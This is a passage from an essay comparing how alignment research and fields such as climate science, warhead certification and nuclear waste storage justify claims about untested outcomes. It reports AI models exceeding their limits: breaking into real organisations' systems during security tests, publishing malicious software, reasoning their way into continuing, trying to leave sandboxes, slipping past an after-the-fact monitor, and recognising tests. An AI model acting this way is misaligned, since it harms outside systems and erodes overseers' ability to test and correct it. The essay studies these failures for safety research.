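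Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third. The method assumes that it will keep falling by about the same fraction with each tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
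| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | about 1 in 15 |

Only the first two rows come from testing, and the rest are forecasts. In the real experiments, forecasts of this kind worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. But the method works only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It can estimate how bad the worst case will be among a million familiar situations, but not among situations of a kind that the testers left out.

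### Break-ins that testing did not predict

Developers found out about such a situation in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and the company later found a seventh. The models' task was to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open.

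The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents more as an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic accepted these descriptions as sincere. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real.

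A longer investigation, which Anthropic reported in September, overturned much of this. Researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When the researchers added clues that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

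The model that had stopped was also less reassuring than it had seemed. When researchers reran it from the same point, it backed off in only about 5% of attempts. Its good behaviour in July had been mostly luck, which nobody could have learned from a single run.

Anthropic had tested its models' alignment before release, and writes that this testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The tests had found milder cases, which earlier reports described, such as a model that called price-fixing unethical and then reasoned its way into doing it. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at legitimate obstacles. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful,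 so Anthropic released it.

The company now considers that a mistake. Researchers resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, using a wider range of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. The small difference in the original tests was probably real.

The main gap in the tests was that Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, so 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only a 4% chance of including one. When Anthropic later simulated that kind of exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so 82% is probably too high for ordinary use. Still,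 the two figures suggest that the circumstances were rare but that the model often reacted to them harmfully. One test of the right kind would have helped much more than extra runs of the existing tests.

Anthropic tried several models in the new exercise, and in a second one that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a closed computing environment, or sandbox:

| Model, roughly oldest first | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
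|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models do much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But on the security exercise they do no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, and a researcher with only the second column of results would have judged Sonnet 4.6 the worst model. These tests are also hindcasts, in the sense that Anthropic designed them to reproduce failures it already knew about, which does not show that they would reveal the next one.

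Anthropic also cannot tell from the simulation how often the models would take severely harmful actions in a real system that they mistook for a simulation, which is what matters for the incidents. In the simulation, the models took such actions only when they had described something about their surroundings as fake, which was correct.

Tests of monitoring gave mixed results. The filters on a publicly released Claude model would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth. But a separate monitor, which reviews a model's actions and reasoning afterwards, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the reasoning visible, the monitor too had accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

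The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in late July. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises, with no known harm. A configuration mistake cannot explain these actions, because this time the testers had switched on internet access deliberately. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* attributes 17 of the 19 to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

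Anthropic's simulated security exercise also covered the kinds of behaviour seen in the institute's tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, partly because they were less likely to conclude that their surroundings were fake. Even when they did conclude this, they took severely harmful actions less often.

That is encouraging, but models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested, and METR's *Notes* report that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from tests of ability. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognizing the test.

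## Where the comparison with climate science holds and where it fails

People often compare AI risk with climate change, but mostly to draw lessons for policy. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, for example, advises campaigners to build organisations and political relationships long before the technical solutions exist. *Notes from the other existential risk* asks whether work on preventing AI harms is crowding out work on coping with them, as cutting emissions long crowded out adaptation to a warmer climate. An article at Kairos.fm argues that people working on AI governance ignore lessons from climate governance about precaution and systemic risk.

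There appears to be no published comparison of the two fields' methods, meaning how each one justifies claims about something nobody has observed. A few authors have compared single parts, and their arguments help to fill in this table:

| Part of the method | Climate science | Does alignment research have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governing theory | Conservation of energy, laws of radiation | No, only general arguments about goals |
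| Simulation | Equations that produce a future climate | Weak version: current AI models in simulated surroundings |
| Stand-ins | The ice age and the Pliocene | Yes, but with no way to correct for the differences |
| Checks on old predictions | 17 projections scored against measurements | Weak version: a few successes, mostly without numbers |
| Many independent models | Dozens, partly independent | Weak version: a few risk models with shared inputs |
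| Scenarios | Emissions paths, each with a range of warming | Weak version: scenarios with no agreed way to calculate the outcome |
| Combined evidence | One range from three lines of evidence | No, only expert estimates that differ enormously |

### What the two fields share

Researchers in both fields make predictions about something unprecedented, and they cannot test the main ones directly before people have to act on them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes this problem for AI catastrophes. Validating a risk model requires outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. A projection of 4 °C of warming has the same problem.

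The two fields have also responded similarly. Jackson and colleagues think people should judge a risk model by how well it suits its intended use, which is close to Parker's adequacy for purpose. A model that leaves out many of the ways AI could cause harm may still show which of two safeguards helps more. But it gives only a lower bound on total risk, so a regulator should not rely on it to declare a system safe.

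Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human CO2 emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. His estimate shows that a speculative claim is not necessarily wrong, according to a 2026 essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence. This precedent for taking a claim seriously before it is proven helps alignment researchers less than it might seem to, because laboratory experiments had already shown that CO2 absorbs heat. Arrhenius was estimating the size of an effect whose mechanism was already known.

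### The parts that alignment research has in a weaker form

A climate model simulates the planet's future climate using equations that already hold today. Alignment researchers can put a current AI model into a simulated company or computer network, but this simulates only the surroundings, not the future system. Scaling laws can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they are little help in predicting whether it will break rules. A developer can find out how a system with ten times as much training would behave only by training it.

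Small models that researchers train to misbehave serve much the same purpose as past climates. *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this kind of work to studying human medicine using only lab mice, and adds that even good results with human-like AI might not carry over to systems far beyond human abilities. The ice age is an imperfect stand-in too, but climate scientists can estimate how imperfect. Cooper and colleagues could correct for the ice age's different feedbacks because they could run atmospheric models with the ocean temperatures of either climate. But when Anthropic's reward-hacking variant of Opus 4.8 attacked in 38% of runs, nobody had a model for converting that figure into a rate for ordinary training.

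Some old predictions about AI have come true. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop, and Planned Obsolescence notes that we now know they would. Thousands of public examples also show agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, much as theorists had warned. It is hard to score these predictions because most of the warnings didn't specify how often or when these things would happen. Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in emissions forecasts from errors in climate models, but alignment research has no equivalent formula for telling whether a prediction failed because it misjudged how developers would train a system or because its theory of what that training does was wrong.

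Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing one method directly from climate science. Researchers would maintain several risk models with different assumptions and average the results, giving more weight to the models with more predictive skill. They cite evidence that this works in weather forecasting. But that is a weather-like task in Smith's sense, and there is no archive of AI catastrophes to measure a risk model's skill against.

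They also argue that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions agree. Parker's objection to this argument in climate science applies here too, because AI risk models may rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts. Some groups now use language models to simulate the experts, which Jackson and colleagues warn is circular because the estimates then come from the kind of system under study. Agreement about how safeguards rank may be more useful, since two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still rank one safeguard above another.

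Another weakness is that most current risk models treat the steps of a scenario as independent. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a single underlying ability determines success at every step, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities do tend to rise together, but modelling this takes a lot of data, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

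Scenarios work well in climate science partly because emissions affect global temperature mainly through one quantity, radiative forcing. Seven emissions paths can therefore cover most of the plausible range. *To Address AI Risks* treats AI capability as a similar single factor behind many harms, but concedes that nobody can measure capabilities or risks as objectively as warming. Without a comparable measure, researchers have to choose stories about what might go wrong, and they can't tell how much of the total risk those stories cover.

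Nor has anyone combined theory, stand-ins, trends and incidents into a single range, as Sherwood and colleagues did for climate sensitivity. Policymakers mostly get experts' probabilities instead. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn argues that a single probability hides how much of the answer is ignorance, and proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one:

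- how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe
- how strongly it supports no catastrophe
- how much is simply unknown

A 25% probability of catastrophe could come from an expert who assigns 0.25 to evidence for catastrophe, 0.75 to evidence against it and 0 to what is unknown, or from one who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In both cases a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe. The first expert claims to know a great deal and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second has almost no evidence either way, so they can rule out almost nothing. Reporting all three numbers would make disagreements easier to understand, but it would not supply the missing evidence.

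### No law from training to behaviour

The most serious theoretical gap is that no known law links an AI system's training to its behaviour in the way that conservation of energy links forcing to warming on any planet, including one nobody has seen. *Position* (2026), a paper on what a science of AI would require, observes that most AI research does not aim for theories that make accurate predictions across different kinds of experiment.

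Physical laws help climate scientists rule out some answers even where they don't determine the right one. Nobody can derive the cloud feedback from conservation of energy, but whatever the clouds do, the planet's energy budget has to add up. When the learned climate models wrongly predicted that the land would cool, their developers at least knew from physics that it should have warmed. Alignment researchers are in a worse position because they have no comparable laws for recognizing such an error.

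In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to point to similar past cases (a *reference class*), as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. No AI system has caused human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that substitutes such as the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.

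The second way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, because an impact is a purely physical event. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any they have seen will occur. The future of AI depends on technological progress and governance, and there is no comparable theory of either.

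That leaves personal judgment, backed by the forecaster's track record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. Comparing track records cannot settle this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and a second who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better score.

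This is a good argument against treating an extinction probability as a measurement, and climate scientists show similar caution when they decline to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. But the argument applies to only a limited part of alignment research. Researchers can collect thousands of cases of a current model trying to leave a sandbox, so estimates of that behavior have a reference class. It is harder to predict whether the next model will behave similarly, though researchers can compare it with several earlier models. The argument is strongest for systems that can outwit their overseers, because none of the earlier models had that ability.

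Planned Obsolescence, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself but agrees that there are good reasons to base policy on established science. It says the evidence on AI risk will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence on greenhouse gases, and warns that waiting for scientific proof could be fatal when the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. Still, it suggests that scientists might reach a consensus about AI much faster than they did about the climate, because each new model gives them more to test.

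### Whether alignment can become a science first

Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, is more pessimistic. Soares argues that AI researchers once tried to understand how minds work but now mostly train enormous networks without knowing how these produce their answers. A real science, in this view, would have several teams with competing theories of how AI systems will think when developers scale them up. The teams would show their understanding by predicting strange failures, or by writing programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does.

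Soares expects three obstacles even if people try to build such a science. The first is that whatever helps researchers direct an AI system will probably also help them make it more powerful, and the gains in power may come sooner. Climate science has no close equivalent, because improving a theory of clouds does not add to global warming.

Second, officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones without a mature theory. One company might say that its model rarely produces offensive text, another that its model failed a test of deception, and a third that it will have AI systems monitor one another. A regulator would have no agreed basis for comparing these claims. The IPCC, by contrast, could judge the hot CMIP6 models against its separate estimate of climate sensitivity.

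The third obstacle is that a theory has to work the first time a system could really take control. Soares compares this with Newtonian mechanics, which had passed an enormous number of tests but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. Climate scientists also have only one planet to apply their theory to, but they can watch its temperature rise over decades and revise their estimates while people can still act on them.

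One commenter on the essay found it odd to say that AI became less scientific just as working systems became available to study. The commenter cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published theory of flight was wrong and collected better data by building gliders. This is a fair defence of experiments, and alignment research has also produced several surprising results by building things, including emergent misalignment. But it does not fully answer the third obstacle, because the Wright brothers could crash many times and still try again.

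### Laws, trends and the growth of knowledge

A more philosophical dispute is whether predicting AI differs from predicting the climate in degree or in kind. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI is only harder to predict, and that forecasters can use laws and trends for both. For instance, if computing power keeps getting cheaper at a known rate, they can work out when a given amount will be affordable.

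Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, replied that the difference is one of kind. Climate predictions use laws, which hold everywhere and always, while predictions about AI use trends, which can stop. Masrani draws on an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because someone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it.
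3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Recent events support Masrani's warning against treating trends as laws. A forecaster who expected OpenAI's pretraining loss to keep declining as it had before would have missed the acceleration of 2026, though Masrani emphasizes trends that stop. Masrani's example of a completely nonsensical prediction, that artificial general intelligence would arrive within 50 years, looks far less absurd five years later.

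Masrani also draws too sharp a line between laws and trends. Estimates of climate sensitivity depend on observations and partly fitted cloud formulas as well as on laws. Masrani does not defend those more detailed projections, and regards climate predictions 80 or 100 years ahead as basically meaningless because forecasters lack the necessary information. That is too dismissive of global temperature projections. Most of the old ones have held up well, though none is yet 80 years old.

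Popper's argument does not rule out predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold. Climate projections have this form, and alignment claims can too. For example, predicting that a model will cheat elsewhere if its developer rewards a particular kind of cheating does not require predicting the course of history. Popper's argument is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive than for research on how a given kind of training affects behaviour. But it also limits that research if future systems use training methods that nobody has invented yet, because researchers cannot state the condition precisely enough to test it.

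### A system that its developers keep changing

The Earth's feedbacks change slowly, and scientists have measured the same planet for more than 150 years. AI developers release a new model every few months, and its behaviour can differ greatly from the last one's, so measurements of one model may not apply to the next. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5 tried to get out in most runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried.

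The pace of change can even spoil an experiment while it is running. Planned Obsolescence describes a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down a little. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, because they did not want to risk doing their usual work without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect a related problem with cyberattacks. As attackers use AI more routinely, researchers will find it harder to say how much damage attackers would have done without it.

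People's choices affect the climate too, but climate scientists can mostly keep them separate from the physics. In the equation T = F/λ, emissions policy changes the forcing F but barely changes the feedback parameter λ. If a government cuts emissions in response to an alarming projection, scientists can use the same model to calculate the result. But when an AI developer retrains a system because of an alarming test result, the retraining changes the counterpart of λ.

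This makes predictions about AI harder to score. Suppose researchers warn that a planned model will deceive its users, the developer changes the training, and the finished model is honest. The warning may have been right about the original plan or wrong from the start. The developer could find out by also training the model as first planned, but training a large model twice is expensive. Worse, the developer may have trained the model to pass the test that worried people without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

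### When the system recognises the test

Satellite observation does not change how the atmosphere behaves, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues listed such evaluation awareness among the problems with test data. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Researchers therefore had very few runs in which the model did not consider this possibility, although the figure does not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

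Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and always behaves well when it does. In the other 10%, it breaks a rule one time in five. Its failure rate in the tests is then 2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, its failure rate there is 18%. Repeating the tests would only make the estimate of the 2% more precise.

A model could also look more dangerous in tests than it is in real use, if it acts harmfully only when it treats its surroundings as fake. In the simulations that followed the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's models took severely harmful actions only after describing something about their surroundings as fake. Researchers may not know whether a test overstates or understates the danger, so they can't simply add a safety margin to the measured rate.

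Climate measurements can also be biased. For example, a false cooling trend appeared when weather stations in warmer places stopped reporting. But the stations did not stop because of what researchers were trying to find out, and a like-for-like comparison removed the error. To correct for evaluation awareness, researchers would have to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it does not suspect a test, and they have trouble observing the latter.

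Soares gives a version of this argument that does not depend on the model recognising an artificial test. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse power as a dictator, so it lets him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still remove him. Once he commands the army, his options are different, even if he always knew what was real. Making tests more realistic would help with evaluation awareness, but it would not give the system the kind of power that worries researchers.

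### What more of the same data cannot show

Economists use the term *identification problem* for a question that stays open however much data of one kind people collect. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, ask whether AI systems will handle such problems better than people do, and see no sign that current methods are heading that way. Their framework also clarifies the problem of predicting how a superintelligent system would behave, though they don't attempt that prediction themselves. They count climate modelling as an identification problem because there is only one climate history and several models fit it reasonably well.

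Their clearest example is an election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who did not answer, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would leave that range almost unchanged. Pollsters get a single number by assuming that people who do not respond resemble those who do.

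The same reasoning applies to tests of AI. Suppose a developer's tests represent 90% of the situations a model will encounter, and the model misbehaves in 1% of the situations they represent. If nobody knows anything about the remaining 10%, the overall rate of misbehavior could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. For a system that nobody has built yet, the tested share is zero and the range is 0 to 100%. Only an assumption about how the future system resembles present ones can narrow that range.

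Climate scientists also need assumptions to extrapolate, but many of theirs come from well-tested physics. The strongest assumption alignment researchers have is usually that the next model will resemble the last one, and the sandbox results make that hard to rely on. Dominitz and Manski's general rule is that stronger assumptions give more precise but less trustworthy conclusions.

People can still choose a policy without giving each model a probability, and Manski and others have proposed a way to do this for climate policy. They work out the most by which each policy could fall short of the best available choice, then pick the policy for which that shortfall is smallest. Suppose strict safeguards on an AI system lead to a loss of 10 whether or not it is dangerous, while light safeguards lead to no loss if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Strict safeguards can fall short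 of the best choice by at most 10, and light ones by as much as 90, so the rule favours strict safeguards. The result depends on which possibilities people include and how bad they think each would be, and alignment researchers disagree about both.

### What alignment researchers can do that climate scientists cannot

Alignment researchers can run controlled experiments on the system they study. Anthropic did so when it compared two versions of Mythos 5 and reran the break-ins with altered evidence. Climate scientists can restart the Earth in 1979 with a warmer eastern Pacific and see whether global warming speeds up, but only in a model. Alignment researchers can also repeat a run hundreds of times, so chance is a much smaller problem for them than internal variability is for climate scientists.

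AI researchers also have access to the system's internal workings. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that many researchers think watching what a model does will never be enough to guarantee safety, partly because the model might be deceptive. Interpretability research tries to solve this by examining the computations between a model's input and its output. Researchers can record every number in a network but have no equations relating those numbers to its behaviour, whereas climate scientists know the main equations but can measure only some of what happens in the atmosphere and ocean.

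If interpretability succeeded, it could supply some of the missing theory and show when a model is treating an input as a likely test. Soares regards it as an important foundation for a future science of AI minds. But a researcher who finds the internal signs of deception in today's models still has to assume that deception will look similar in later ones. Soares thinks this step from the laboratory to the real situation would depend on a new and largely untested theory.

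Speed may be alignment research's most underused advantage over climate science. A researcher can publish a prediction about the next model and check it within months instead of decades. If a group gave probabilities for 20 behaviours in each new model, and developers released four models a year, it would have 400 outcomes after five years. It could then check whether the behaviours it had rated 50% likely occurred about half the time.

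Such an archive would make part of alignment research weather-like, in Smith's sense. Researchers could learn which theories and stand-ins give good predictions from one model to the next, and discard the rest. But every outcome in the archive would come from a system that people could still test and switch off, so accurate predictions in the archive would be much weaker evidence about a system that could prevent people from testing it or switching it off.

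## Other fields that reason about what they cannot test

Climate science is one of several fields that governments rely on even though no one can check their main claims in advance. US laboratories certify nuclear warheads without exploding them. Sweden has approved a store meant to contain nuclear waste for a million years. Cryptographers design codes to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each of these fields has its own method and record, and any of them could be a closer analogue for alignment research than climate science is.

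### Warheads without test explosions

In 1992, after more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the United States began a moratorium on testing, but its warheads kept ageing. Every year, the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories must tell the Secretary of Energy whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the directors must also say whether they think testing needs to resume the following year.

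The laboratories test nearly everything short of a nuclear explosion. They take warheads apart and inspect them. They set off the conventional explosive around a substitute metal and take X-ray images of the implosion, and they compress real plutonium in experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. To study ageing, they have mixed ordinary plutonium with a more radioactive form of plutonium, which makes a sample age about 16 times as fast. Computer simulations combine these results into a prediction for the whole weapon, and scientists check the simulations against measurements from the old nuclear tests.

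In 2001 the laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed it in 2004. The framework divides an explosion into "gates", critical stages that the weapon must get through, and compares two numbers at each gate:

confidence ratio = M / U

M is the margin between the expected performance and the lowest performance that would suffice. U is the combined uncertainty in those two values. In an invented example, a weapon's first stage must release 100 units of energy to ignite the second and is expected to release 130, so M is 30. If the expected output is uncertain by 10 and the threshold by 8, U is √(10² + 8²), or about 13, and M/U is 2.3. If ageing lowers the expected output to 120 and raises its uncertainty to 18, M/U falls to about 1. The laboratories could then replace a part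 to increase M, or run experiments to reduce U.

The National Academies called QMU "sound and valuable", but noted that it does not replace the older methods of assessment. The uncertainty term, U, can include only the errors that somebody has thought of. During the testing era, designers knew which specifications worked but had rarely measured where a weapon would start to fail, so the threshold may be less certain than the expected output. The moratorium also prevents the tests that could prove a certification wrong.

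Experts can therefore disagree for years about how urgent a repair is. The US nuclear security agency wants to make new plutonium cores to replace ageing ones. In August 2026 it released the full summary of a JASON study on plutonium ageing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the findings cast doubt on the need for haste, but the group campaigns against the new cores, so its reading is not neutral.

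Weapon scientists have a large advantage over climate scientists because their predecessors conducted explosive tests of warheads with nearly the same design. They only have to extrapolate to the effects of age and repairs. The old tests are less useful for a new design. The National Academies were asked whether QMU could also support a planned replacement warhead without new tests. The answer for any new design depends on how much it differs from tested ones.

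An AI developer who predicts the next model's behaviour from the last one's is in a similar position, except that the next model may differ much more from the last than an old warhead does from a new one. Developers could also compare margins with uncertainties where harm requires an ability they can measure, such as the skill needed to break out of a sandbox. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some test environments no longer have any margin. The method is harder to apply to a model's willingness to cause harm, because nobody has found a threshold for it.

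Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, treat weapon simulations and climate models as cases of one problem. Both systems have thresholds and strong interactions, so testing the parts one by one does not validate the whole. Sornette and colleagues accept that nobody can prove such a model true, but they argue that trust can build up through a series of tests:

new trust = old trust × F

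F is above 1 if the model passes a test and below 1 if it fails. Its size depends on how well the model predicted the result, how well rival models could have done, and how novel the test was. By this standard, the ice age was a valuable test of CESM2 because it was so unlike the twentieth century, while another thousand runs of a familiar alignment test would add little. The novelty score is the weak point, because experts have to choose it by judgement when the tests do not overlap with the intended use, and they will often disagree.

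### A million years underground

Spent nuclear fuel takes roughly 100,000 years to become no more toxic than the uranium ore it came from. In January 2022 the Swedish government approved a repository for it at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. The company responsible, SKB, plans to bury about 6,000 canisters some 500 metres down in very old rock. Each canister has an iron insert inside a copper shell 5 cm thick, and SKB will surround it with clay that swells when wet.

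SKB's scientists could not test this for a million years, so they built a safety assessment. They listed the events and processes that might affect the repository, and grouped them into scenarios. The main scenario repeats the last ice-age cycle, which took about 120,000 years. In others, meltwater from a glacier washes away the clay, or an earthquake breaks a canister. For each scenario, they calculated how much radioactive material would escape, how it would travel through the rock, and what dose people living above would receive. The total risk is:

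risk = 0.073 × Σ (pᵢ × Dᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a scenario, Dᵢ is the yearly dose in sieverts, and 0.073 is the assumed risk of serious harm per sievert. Swedish rules limit the risk to one in a million per year for the most exposed group. That corresponds to a dose of 0.014 millisieverts (mSv), around 1% of what people receive from natural sources. If one scenario were certain and gave 0.002 mSv, and another had a 10% chance of giving 0.05 mSv, the expected dose would be 0.007 mSv, half the limit. In its 2011 assessment, SKB found that the repository would meet the limit, and that on average fewer than one of the 6,000 canisters would fail within a million years.

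The result depends heavily on how fast copper corrodes. Laboratory experiments last years or decades, so researchers also look for natural and archaeological analogues, much as climate scientists use past climates. One is a bronze cannon, made mostly of copper, that sank with the Swedish warship *Kronan* in 1676 and lay in clay on the seabed for three centuries. It corroded by about 0.15 micrometres a year. At that rate a 5 cm shell would last about 330,000 years, and SKB expects slower corrosion in deep rock, where there is almost no oxygen. However, analogues are biased towards slow corrosion, because copper that corroded away completely left nothing to find.

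Some Swedish researchers reported that copper corrodes even in pure water without oxygen. Other groups mostly failed to reproduce this, but in 2018 a Swedish court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB had provided more evidence about the canisters. The government approved it in 2022.

The proposed US nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada shows how the choice of period matters. Regulators first required doses to be calculated for 10,000 years. In 2004 a court rejected that period because the National Academies had advised that the highest doses might come much later. The revised rules allow 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 mSv a year after that, up to a million years. The Department of Energy calculated peak average doses of about 0.0024 mSv a year for the first period and 0.02 mSv a year for the second, far below both limits.

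In the 1990s, researchers at the site found chlorine-36 from atmospheric bomb tests deep in the mountain, which implied that some water had travelled down about 300 metres in under 50 years, much faster than expected. A later team could not reproduce the finding, and nobody fully resolved the discrepancy. The project stalled for political reasons, so neither the predicted doses nor the fast flow of water will be tested there.

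A repository already in use provides a little evidence. In 2014, a drum burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which holds waste from the weapons programme, and released a small amount of radioactivity. Workers had packed the drum with the wrong absorbent. We can learn almost nothing from the failure about the next 10,000 years, but people and procedures caused it, as they caused the configuration mistake behind the break-ins by Claude models.

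Designers of nuclear waste repositories guard against what they don't know by using several barriers, so that the clay and rock still slow a leak if the copper canister fails. AI developers similarly combine training, monitoring and sandboxes. But a capable AI system might search for a path through all the barriers at once, which groundwater does not do. The chance that every barrier fails could then be much higher than the figure obtained by multiplying their separate probabilities of failure.

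### Proof against attackers nobody has met

Cryptographers assume an opponent will search for a way to break their code. They cannot list every method the opponent might try, so they try to prove something about all possible methods. The usual proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could break the code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard.

In 1979, Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme simple enough to follow by hand. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes. With N = 77, the number 15 becomes 71, because 15² is 225 and 225 − 2 × 77 is 71. Four numbers below 77 give 71: 15, 29, 48 and 62.

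Anyone with a machine that breaks the code by finding such numbers can also use it to factor N, no matter how the machine works. To factor 77, for example, they pick 15, square it and give the machine only the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 71. All four numbers give 71, so the machine's answer cannot depend on which one they picked. If it returns 29, the difference from 15 is 14, and the largest number that divides both 14 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 48 also works, while 15 and 62 do not, so each attempt has an even chance of success.

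This proof covers an attack whether or not anyone anticipated it. But it assumes that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer could factor quickly, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" codes based on other problems. The main evidence that a problem is hard is that many able people have failed to solve it.

### Why Shimi looks to computer science

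These proofs belong to the wider field of theoretical computer science. Adam Shimi, who compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared, draws on that field because, in Shimi's view, its researchers are unusually good at getting knowledge from unlikely places, including their own failures to prove things. Shimi uses three examples to make sense of well-known alignment arguments.

The simplex algorithm, which companies use to plan production and transport, is fast in practice but would take exponentially long on the worst possible inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the worst inputs are so isolated that a small random change to one makes it easy. Shimi sees the same pattern in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, where goals that do not favour keeping options open are rare. A developer who tried to give an AI such a goal and got it slightly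 wrong might give it a dangerous one instead.

Shimi also borrows the logic of reductions to answer the objection that Goodhart's law assumes a fixed "true" goal, whereas what people want keeps changing. If a fixed goal is already hard to meet and a changing one is harder, the difficulty remains. People dispute whether a changing goal is harder, but that question is more precise than the original objection.

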